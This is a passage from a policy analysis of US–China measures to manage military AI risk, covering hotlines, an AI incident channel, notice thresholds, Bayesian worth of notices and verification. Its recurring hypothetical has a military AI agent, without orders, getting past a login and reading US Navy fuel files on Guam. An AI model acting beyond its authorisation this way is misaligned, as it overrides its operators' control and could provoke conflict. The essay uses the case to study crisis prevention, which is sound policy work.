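*Was There Really a Red Telephone Hotline During the Cold War?* finds no evidence that anyone ever used the American–Soviet hotline to avert a nuclear disaster. Such evidence would be hard to obtain even if the hotline had worked, because a war that a call prevented would not appear in the statistics.

Even a very useful hotline would leave a record much like that of a useless one. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War. Suppose, for illustration, that each would have had a 5 per cent chance of ending in war without the hotline, and that the hotline halved that chance. The chance of seeing no war in all 11 episodes would be 57 per cent without the hotline (0.95¹¹) and 76 per cent with it (0.975¹¹). An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that the hotline halves the risk should,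 after seeing no war, raise that to only about 57 per cent.

Case studies help because they follow what leaders wrote and did, but their findings depend on which cases researchers choose. The 2020 study of the hotline acknowledges that it looked only at two crises that ended well, so it cannot show whether similar messages would have failed in other crises.

INCSEA may not have caused all of the drop from 100 incidents a year to 40, though the drop is too large to be chance. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted only in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The first round took place in October 1971, in the same week that the two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow, another U.S. Naval Institute article notes. Soviet captains might have behaved better during that thaw even without an agreement. The American proposal for the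 MMCA similarly stalled until relations warmed around President Jiang Zemin's visit to the United States in 1997, according to *US Return to Asia* (2012), a Chinese commentary published in translation by Watching America.

Stephen Burgess of the US Air War College told the South China Morning Post (*Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*) that a future American–Chinese naval or air agreement would require better relations and restraint over Taiwan and the South China Sea. If he is right, governments sign such agreements when they need them least, and the agreements are tested later, when relations worsen.

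The events of September 1983 are therefore better evidence for INCSEA than the fall in incidents after 1972. Relations were close to their worst in decades, so a thaw cannot explain why Soviet ships stopped interfering after the American protest. The account comes from American admirals, who had reason to be proud of the agreement, and Moscow may have had other motives for stopping. But a working agreement should lead to changed behaviour after a complaint, as happened here. The American–Chinese record has no comparable case from a period of high tension. In August 2022 and February 2023, Beijing cut off or refused the contact through which Washington could have complained.

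## How would an AI incident channel and related measures work?

An AI incident channel would let one government tell the other that an AI system had caused an accident, ideally before the other decided it was under attack. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel, but two months later their public statements still did not explain what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

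In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. The proposal leaves many choices open.

Suppose a PLA unit uses an AI agent to collect public shipping data. During a dispute over Taiwan, the agent gets past a login page and reads files on a server that schedules fuel deliveries to the US Navy on Guam. Nobody told it to break in. American technicians who found the traces might conclude that China was preparing to cut off the fleet's fuel.

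### Reporting the accident at home

Beijing can warn Washington only about accidents it knows about, so someone in a PLA unit that uses an AI agent has to notice what the agent did and report it. The unit may keep quiet because it fears punishment, or because its work is secret even from the officials who run the channel.

Governments also depend on companies to detect and report incidents, and OpenAI took more than seven weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House's September accord with AI companies sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. China's government has broad authority over its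 technology companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, so a company's report could go to one that has no contact with Washington.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh propose in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that work on the channel start now, because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. Under either approach, each government would still have to decide whether a military unit must report an AI accident to officials outside its chain of command, and how soon.

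### What counts as an incident

Once Beijing knows what happened on Guam, it has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause severe physical or economic damage, such as an AI system mistakenly launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response.

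Triolo and Chan were predicting what the governments might choose, not drafting a complete rule. But if each test stood alone, the three would often disagree:

| Event | Unauthorised access by an agent | Serious harm | Danger requiring an urgent, large-scale response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads the Navy's fuel schedules | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
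| A drone boat hits a destroyer | No | Yes, if the damage is serious | Unclear |
| A chatbot's error sends a boarding party towards a ship | No | Not before the boarding | Probably not |

The intrusion on Guam could start a crisis, but it fails two of the three tests. Harm is a poor threshold for preventing misperception because the victim may believe it is under attack even if the intruder has damaged nothing. A military threshold could instead be based on whether the other side might mistake the event for an attack. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September Bessent described the American proposal as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security. That wording is broad enough to include the Guam intrusion, but each government would interpret it for itself.

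Under the framework in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, officials would escalate immediately, without waiting for harm, if a developer lost control of a model or if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They would rank most other events on a five-level scale of severity. But the framework excludes military use, so it would need a separate rule for the PLA's agent.

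A low threshold also has drawbacks, because sending a notice means admitting a mistake, and too many notices could make the urgent ones easy to miss. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by the time of the Australian hearing. The governments could share minor events in a regular exchange and reserve notices for urgent ones. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) make a similar distinction between continuous information sharing and formal incident reports.

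### Sending a message that the receiver will trust

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with technical support from CAISI, the government's AI testing body. The State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and has the technical knowledge that diplomats lack.

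They prefer civilian offices because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. The existing lines are also slow or unreliable. Officials must give 48 hours' notice for a call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries. Elmgren and Koh say that calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001.

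Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world to the existing defence channels. A drone boat collision would clearly belong there. The Guam case is harder to place because a military agent entered a computer network. Beijing could save time by sending the notice to both offices, but each extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

Any office that takes part needs staff who can understand the messages. Triolo expects both governments to assign technical staff to the channel. That may strain the American testing body, which has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, according to Lee and Hedlin. They add that China has no comparable central body.

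The receiver also has to know that the message is genuine. AI can imitate an official's voice or writing, so a third party could send Washington a fake Chinese confession or denial. In a reply to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, proposes agreed procedures for verifying text and voice messages, and a promise that neither side will use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications. Such procedures can confirm that Beijing sent a message, but not that the message is true.

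In the Guam case, a useful notice might give the agent's network addresses and the time of entry, state that nobody ordered the intrusion and confirm that the unit has stopped the agent. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry only factual, technical information and to leave attribution to other forums. That rule could keep out arguments about blame, but if officials applied it too strictly, it would also exclude the statement Washington most needs, that the agent was Chinese and had no orders to break in.

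### Checking the notice and replying

American technicians would compare the notice with their own logs. If the addresses and times match, Washington would have some reason to believe the rest of the notice. Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, calls for crisis channels to include technical ways of telling a genuine failure from a hostile act, but he does not explain how they would work. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure.

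Suppose Beijing's notice mentions one server, but American technicians have found the agent on three. The PLA unit may have poor records, or Beijing may be hiding something. Washington could ask about the other two servers, but the question would reveal how much its technicians can detect. If it only acknowledged the notice, it would protect that secret but still not know why the counts differ. The governments could agree in advance on a minimum reply, such as an acknowledgement within an hour and a named contact for questions.

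Officials also need to know when to alert the president. Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. A fuel server on Guam, for example, might or might not qualify. An agreed list of critical systems would settle such cases faster, but it would also show each military the other's most valuable targets.

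### Reviewing the event later

Godek and Elmgren take the MMCA, the maritime agreement of 1998, as their model for a standing dialogue. Such a dialogue can hold reviews after tensions have eased, so the model can still be useful even though the two governments did not use the MMCA to resolve the Hainan crisis and Beijing suspended its meetings in 2022. The meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In Shanghai in November 2026, officers reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters over the past year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

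A review of the Guam intrusion would let Washington ask why the agent broke in and what Beijing had changed since. Washington could also check whether Beijing had been honest in its original notice. If American logs showed that the agent kept copying files after Beijing claimed to have stopped it, Washington would trust the next Chinese notice less.

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, also argue that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Steve Kelly and two colleagues had travelled to China that spring to discuss how humans might lose control of AI, and they concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that there was a basis for structured talks on that risk.

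### What a notice is worth

Bayes' rule can show how much a notice should change the receiver's mind. Suppose American officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely explanations for the intrusion on Guam. They expect Beijing to send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents. They also expect it to claim an accident falsely after 20 per cent of attacks. If a notice arrives, the probability of an accident is:

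(0.50 × 0.80) ÷ (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.80

If no notice arrives, the probability is:

(0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.20

Without a channel, the officials would still have put the chance of an attack at 50 per cent. The channel makes silence alarming, because if the PLA unit hides its mistake, Washington will now think an attack is four times as likely as an accident.

The result also depends on what officials believed before the intrusion. With the same rates of honest and false notices, the figures are:

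| Chance of an accident before | After a notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (calm period) | 97% | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% (crisis) | 50% | 6% |

In a crisis, a notice only brings the officials back to even odds, while silence makes them almost certain of an attack.

If attackers claim an accident as often as honest governments report one, a notice doesn't help officials judge whether an accident occurred. Including details that the receiver can check makes false notices harder to send. Suppose the two kinds of notice are equally common, officials initially put the chance of an accident at 50 per cent, and checks expose half of the false notices and none of the honest ones. A notice that passes would then raise that chance to about 67 per cent.

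A notice is also more credible if it arrives before the victim has found the intrusion, because an attacker has little reason to reveal it. If honest governments reported 80 per cent of accidents that early and attackers reported only 2 per cent of attacks, an early notice would raise the probability that the intrusion was an accident from 50 to 98 per cent. Governments can send such early notices only if their companies and military units report to them quickly.

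The channel can be useful before domestic reporting works well, as long as each government knows how patchy the other's reporting is. Suppose Beijing sends notices after only 20 per cent of accidents and falsely reports 5 per cent of attacks as accidents. By the same arithmetic, a notice still raises the chance that an incident was an accident from 50 to 80 per cent, while silence lowers it only to 46 per cent. The channel becomes dangerous if Washington expects notices after most accidents but Beijing's officials hear about only a few.

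### Other measures compared

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Other measures could prevent some incidents or make them easier to interpret, but each would also reveal something to the other country.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What the rival learns | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to intrude into NC3 | A victim takes a spy or a stray agent for an attacker | Which networks are nuclear, if the pledge lists them | The victim finds the intruder and traces it |
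| Shared definitions | Officials use one word for different things | Very little | The two sides label a real event differently |
| Exchanges on testing | Faulty systems enter service | Which faults each side looks for | Perhaps only after an accident |
| Joint exercises | Officials do not know whom to call or how to reply | How the other side makes decisions | One side stays away or sends people without authority |
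| Rules for autonomous vehicles | Vehicles collide or misread each other | Radio frequencies, signals and some programmed reactions | Radar and cameras record the manoeuvre |

### A pledge to stay out of nuclear command systems

Kahl proposes that the United States and China add to the Lima statement a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3. The pledge addresses the danger that a government will mistake an intruder in its nuclear networks for the start of an attack. But a spy who only copies data could claim not to have interfered with anything, and a human hacker working without AI would not break the pledge.

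A promise to stay out of these networks, whatever the purpose or method, would avoid disputes about motive. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, such disputes were the flaw in the 2015 cyber agreement, which banned the theft of trade secrets only when the thief intended to help companies compete. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Under a ban on entry, investigators would still have to prove who had entered, but they would not have to prove intent.

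The pledge would also have greater drawbacks. Both states would lose intelligence about the other's nuclear forces, including information that might reassure them that no launch is coming. They would have to agree on which systems count as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is difficult when warning satellites and communications also serve conventional forces. Beijing could list its nuclear networks, but that would show American planners where to look. Without a list, American operators could break the pledge without knowing it.

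Washington would learn that China had breached the pledge only if it detected the intrusion and traced it to China, so the pledge would depend largely on each government controlling its own hackers. The two presidents could help by requiring their personal approval for any operation near the other side's nuclear systems. An AI agent might still break the pledge without orders, in which case the pledge would make the intrusion look worse and early notice would matter even more.

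### Definitions, tests and exercises

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams began their glossary because they lacked shared definitions of important AI terms. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a webinar with members of the dialogue, Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that everyone agreed governments should manage AI's risks, but the experts kept having to ask which risks they meant, and some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity concerns that AI had amplified.

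The teams published the glossary in August 2024, three months before the Lima statement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation funds the dialogue, credited the publication with leading to the presidents' promise, but this is doubtful because the experts had reached their understanding on nuclear weapons by February. In an incident channel, the glossary would help each side understand the other's notices. If a Chinese notice describes an agent as "autonomous", American officials need to know whether that means it acted without orders or only without a remote pilot.

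Kahl wants the governments to go further and define the events themselves, including the difference between an intentional and an accidental "disruption of function". CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, suggests starting from three groups of risk: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI, and risks to society as a whole. The governments could organise an agenda around these groups, but the groups are too broad for an officer to use when deciding whether to send a notice. Shared definitions are one of the easier measures to agree on because they reveal few secrets.

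Exchanges on testing would address faults before a system enters service. Kahl proposes that the militaries share their principles for testing AI in surveillance, command systems and weapons, and document their processes without handing over code. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think each side should explain how it finds and reduces particular risks, without turning the exchange into a negotiation, and should keep testing whether or not the other does. They warn that the right people must attend. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States sent mostly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

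Exchanging testing methods may help a rival's forces work better. Americans benefit if Chinese warning software gives fewer false alarms, but not if Chinese missiles hit American ships more reliably. The militaries could therefore discuss how to test software for false alarms and leave out how to test whether it finds targets. Even then, a list of tests reveals which faults a military worries about, and may hint at faults it has overlooked. Neither side could tell whether the other ran the tests it described.

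Joint exercises would test people instead. Sun suggests joint crisis simulations, and Kahl proposes that each military announce its own exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems and share the safety lessons afterwards. A joint drill could begin with the Guam notice and measure how long each side takes to reply, which would expose problems such as a missing translator or an unanswered phone before a real emergency. Officials would also learn how their counterparts make decisions. To prevent that, a government might hide its real procedures during the drill, which would be harder to notice than a failure to attend.

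### Rules for autonomous ships and aircraft

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled partly on INCSEA. It would aim to prevent accidents and clarify whether a person intended a machine's actions. For example, a drone boat that suddenly turns towards a destroyer might be attacking, avoiding a fishing boat or malfunctioning because of a software fault.

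Tom Shugart's *Autonomy and International Stability* (CNAS, 2024) applies the idea to uncrewed ships and aircraft. It recommends that the two countries agree on radio frequencies for contacting these vehicles, that they avoid blinding the vehicles' navigation sensors, and that each side have a way to signal that it has lost control of one. Shugart suggests starting with a unilateral American declaration, then amending existing agreements through the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) before attempting a more comprehensive deal.

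Shugart favours rules that the other side can verify. A destroyer's crew can see a drone boat's speed, position, lights and markings, and can compare its broadcast location with radar. The crew cannot readily see whether software or a remote pilot is steering it, or when it is programmed to shoot. Kahl also proposes that a human should have to authorise any use of weapons during routine peacetime encounters. This would address one of the most dangerous failures, but it would be hard to verify because an observer could not tell whether a human or a machine had decided to fire.

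Shugart's own recommendation to ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed vehicles has the same weakness because, as he notes, the presence of such weapons is hard to verify.

Published rules could also help a rival test a vehicle's limits. If a Chinese captain knows that an American drone boat must turn away at a certain distance, he can push it aside by closing to that distance. Shugart notes that a state may provoke an uncrewed vehicle to learn how it is programmed. The agreement should therefore specify safe distances and signals without disclosing how each vehicle reacts when another breaks the rules.

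Such rules will not stop a government that wants a confrontation. In March 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and Shugart thinks an agreement would probably not have prevented this. But rules can limit the damage. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their border, and when their troops clashed in 2020 they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. People still died, but firearms might have killed many more. Trust in the agreements has since eroded.

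### Choosing which crises to govern first

The two governments are unlikely to negotiate all these measures at once. To help them decide where to start, Sisson divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails or a government uses it dangerously. The system then acts, the action has effects such as deaths or damaged equipment, and the harmed state responds. The response may involve more AI and set off another crisis.

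Governments can try to make crises less likely, which Sisson calls governance, or to limit the harm when they occur, which she calls preparedness. Exchanges on testing mainly serve governance, and an incident channel mainly serves preparedness. Lawfare similarly supports crisis hotlines, arguing that states need ways to contain incidents when prevention fails.

To set priorities, Sisson suggests three possible rankings. Officials could multiply each crisis's probability by the seriousness of its effects. They could count the foreseeable ways in which a type of system might cause a crisis. Or they could begin with the technology that is closest to military use. These invented figures show how the rankings can conflict:

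| Crisis | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support system misidentifies a target | 1 in 50 | 500 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Drone boat collides with a warship | 1 in 10 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| AI in a warning system reports a false nuclear attack | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 3 | 8 |

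The nuclear warning system ranks first by expected deaths, the drone boat by number of scenarios, and the decision-support system by readiness for use. The first ranking would change if the chance of a nuclear disaster were 1 in 2 million instead of 1 in 100,000, because expected deaths from the nuclear warning system would fall from 100 to 5, below those from the decision-support system. Nobody has the data to tell which probability is closer to the truth, and Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate them.

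She also lets governments rank crises by how badly they would harm civilians, which would put the nuclear case first without any estimate of its probability. Sun considers readiness for use the most practical criterion, but warns that a seemingly immature technology may suddenly enter service. He would start with systems close to deployment and watch the others. In the example, the two governments would begin with decision-support systems and drone boats and keep nuclear warning under review.

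Sisson sees no reason to expect one ranking to reduce crises more than another. Her method lets American and Chinese officials disagree about a column in a table without accusing each other of planning an attack. If they filled in the table separately and then compared answers, they could start with any crisis that both placed near the top.

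## Should governments handle these risks through direct talks?

Officials can compare such rankings only if their governments are willing to discuss military AI. Experts in both countries urge the governments to hold talks, but American sceptics suspect that Beijing would use them to gain technology or time, and some Chinese commentators suspect that Washington would use them to hold China back.

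### The argument for talking

The case for direct talks rests on four claims:

- Both governments would lose from a war that neither intended.
- Some causes of such a war lie in the rival's software and procedures, which a government cannot repair by itself.
- Officials who understood those systems better, or who heard quickly about an accident, would sometimes act differently.
- The two governments can exchange this information at a cost that is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

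If all four are true, each government has a selfish reason to talk, even to a rival it distrusts. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that talks require "mutual self-interest", not mutual trust. Critics seldom deny that an unintended war would hurt both countries, but they doubt that Beijing would share honest information or act on what it learned. They also think talks have greater drawbacks than supporters admit.

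In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) makes the Chinese case for direct talks. She writes that an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action could look like deliberate hostility, and that distrustful governments may have too little time to tell the difference before they retaliate. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the substantive technical talks it calls for, which leaves Washington to shape much of that agenda.

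On the American side, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler argue in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that military AI is the most manageable AI issue for the two governments to discuss, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. Talks on the misuse of AI are hindered by distrust over COVID-19 and China's use of AI against dissidents, and in commercial AI the two countries' companies are competing for customers.

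A small poll gives this view some support. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that he asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for talks on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six were involved in unofficial talks on AI. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of his respondents through his own contacts, so the poll is a poor guide to general expert opinion. But even people with experience of failed talks thought nuclear risk worth raising.

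Talks could also supply information missing from public sources. Militaries publish far less than companies do. Even among companies, only five of China's ten leading AI developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

### Reassurance before limits

Erica Lonergan points out in War on the Rocks that the September arrangements restrain neither country's AI and contain no means of enforcement, so they would fail as arms control. She thinks it is more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures.

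She sees little prospect of arms control for AI at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new limits of any kind. Limits on AI would also be difficult because the same technology has civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect, and armies do not want to disclose what they have. Nobody yet knows which uses of AI will matter most in war, so a government that accepts a limit might give up an advantage whose size it cannot estimate.

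Confidence-building measures require less, and rivals have adopted them before. Lonergan concedes that governments can easily abandon them and that negotiating can become an end in itself. But she also says they can be useful even when broken, because a departure from the conduct two militaries have agreed is normal can serve as a warning. For example, if Chinese drone boats had always broadcast their positions under an agreement and one night stopped doing so, American officers would know to look more closely, although they would still have to find out whether the boats had been ordered to stop or had malfunctioned.

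Her argument explains why reassurance is easier to agree on than limits, but does not show whether reassurance will work. A study published by CNAS (2024) found that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. Xiao also argued, in a reply to Sisson, that any such measure on AI requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma. The Cold War suggests that suspicion does not have to fall first, which would leave the measures too late to help. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline within a year of nearly going to war.

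### How much can the relationship bear?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He recalls that Chinese diplomats at the 2024 Geneva talks complained about American export controls on AI chips. He also cites PLA strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

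He argues from history that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis frightened their leaders. Within nine months of the crisis, they had agreed on the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have not had a similar scare.

The Geneva talks are weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the relationship, much like past talks on climate. Beijing would have sent diplomats to such a meeting whether or not it wanted chips. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports both readings, because it reports that the Chinese officials hoped to get the export controls lifted and that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

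McGuire wants narrow talks on safety, combined with "maximum pressure". Washington would close the loopholes in its export controls and widen its lead in AI from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so its developers still depend on American technology. If China saw itself falling further behind, he argues, it would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own.

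The nuclear record suggests that a wider American lead in AI would postpone an agreement. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the United States tried to lock in its nuclear lead early in the Cold War, and arms control began only after most of that lead had disappeared. Kimmel sees the closer parallel to AI in China's behavior today, racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind. McGuire could reply that Washington has far more control over China's supply of advanced chips than it ever had over Soviet supplies of uranium. But even if pressure eventually worked, it could raise military risk in the meantime, because a PLA that feared falling two years behind would have more reason to field software before testing it properly.

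Sebastian Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagrees with him about export controls. Mallaby argues that they have failed and that the two countries need an agreement on AI safety, according to The Wire China.

McGuire does not oppose all talks. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, but that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. He and Lonergan therefore agree that binding limits on AI are out of reach for now and that modest talks can be useful. His pressure campaign is compatible with an incident channel if Beijing keeps talking while Washington tightens the controls.

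### Chips, Taiwan and time

So far, Beijing has kept talking. In mid-October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. China's foreign ministry objected, but Xi still discussed AI with Trump in Shenzhen a month later. This one case does not show how Beijing would respond to the much harsher controls that McGuire proposes.

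Each side fears that the other will use safety talks to its own advantage. In Washington, views on the talks do not follow party lines. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property, while the Republican James Lankford supported them and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them. In China, The Korea Times reports, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warns that the language of arms control could turn America's current lead into an international rule, but it supports narrow cooperation on reporting incidents and testing AI agents.

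American critics most fear a "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie analysis, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject it. The exchange would be lopsided because China could keep using the chips after its commitments lapsed, and Washington could not easily verify that China was honoring them in the first place. An incident channel requires no such trade, because each government wants the other's warnings.

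Talks could also help Beijing gain time. Kimmel reports that hawks argue drawn-out negotiations delay changes to a status quo that suits China in some fields. Delay helps Beijing only if Washington holds back during the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this problem through "parallel" action, an idea they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would tell the other how it reduces a risk, but neither would make its own precautions conditional on the other's.

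Xiao's proposal shows how talks could lead to restraint that neither government formally agreed to. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. That would help a single meeting go well. But if officials met every three months and each meeting required a month without new measures beforehand, Washington could not impose new restrictions for a third of the year. American hawks would regard that as a real concession.

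Taiwan poses a different danger. After Pelosi's visit in 2022, Beijing suspended talks on climate change as well as military contacts. If it sees the AI dialogue as similarly important to the relationship, putting civilians in charge will not protect the dialogue from a dispute over Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren found that American and Chinese officials have sustained dialogues that were regular, narrow and valuable to both sides, and a narrow dialogue at least gives Beijing less to withhold.

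### If nobody answers

Beijing has refused calls in past crises and may do so again, but a channel would be worth having even if Beijing answered few calls. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries face a 1 per cent yearly risk of a war that starts with a misread AI accident, that Beijing answers one call in five, and that an answered call prevents the war half the time. The channel would then cut the risk to 0.9 per cent (1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)). Because the war would be between nuclear powers, that reduction is worth far more than the cost of an office and its staff.

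The calculation assumes that an unanswered call does no harm, but it could do a great deal if American officials took silence for guilt or delayed a precaution while waiting for a reply. Washington should therefore plan for the possibility that the channel will fail. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a formal crisis mechanism. Contacts who already know each other may be more willing to answer, but in a crisis they will still need their leaders' permission to speak.

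### What talks give away

Some subjects reveal much more than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask what a state risks when it works with a rival on AI safety research. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. The researchers then apply these risks to different kinds of safety work:

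| Area | Example | A danger of working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming that a model learned from a stated dataset | A partner hides a flaw in the method that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state bends the rules to its own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power for safety research | A partner plants a backdoor or misuses the computers |
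| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon | The tests reveal national security secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. A protocol records what both sides already know, so neither has to disclose anything new. The two sides can develop verification methods in public and pay outsiders to look for hidden flaws.

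Safety work can also make military systems more effective. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes harmful answers less likely but also makes the model more useful. A technique that made a Chinese targeting model follow orders more reliably would make it a better weapon.

The study covers AI safety research in general, and secrecy matters more for command systems, but its distinctions still help to sort the proposals for military talks. An agreed definition of an incident is a protocol. Having American engineers test Chinese targeting software would be an evaluation, which neither military would allow. Explaining in general terms how to test warning software for false alarms falls between the two.

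Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states pursue the same goal independently, from collaboration, in which they work on it together. Coordination reveals less to the other side. For example, both militaries could require every AI-enabled command system to keep logs, without seeing each other's logs.

American officials will need help to judge what they can safely reveal. Private companies lead AI development in the United States, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out, so much of the expertise lies outside government. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that officials prepare with those companies to avoid accidentally revealing secrets, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

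### Promises that nobody can check

Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements to check compliance with a treaty. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked identical from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that told the missiles apart by their neutron emissions. Any trained inspector could repeat the measurement. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out how a model behaves from its internal numbers, but experts do not yet generally accept the resulting evidence as conclusive.

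Better methods would solve only part of the problem. Even an audit that proved which data a Chinese model had learned from would not show how long an officer had spent considering the model's advice.

The need for inspectors depends on what a government would gain by secretly breaking its promise. Neither president has an obvious reason to let software launch nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that Biden and Xi each favoured human control for their own reasons in 2024, and that their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Governments largely keep promises like this without inspectors because they have little to gain by breaking them.

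If the United States and China promised to spend at least ten minutes on every conventional target, the side that kept the promise would fight more slowly, and each would suspect the other of cheating. Without verification, the promise would probably not last beyond the first days of a war. Negotiators can get further with promises that both sides want to keep anyway, or with rules about conduct that radar and cameras can record.

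Even the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, which describes the Chinese as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk.

### Does a safety net invite risk?

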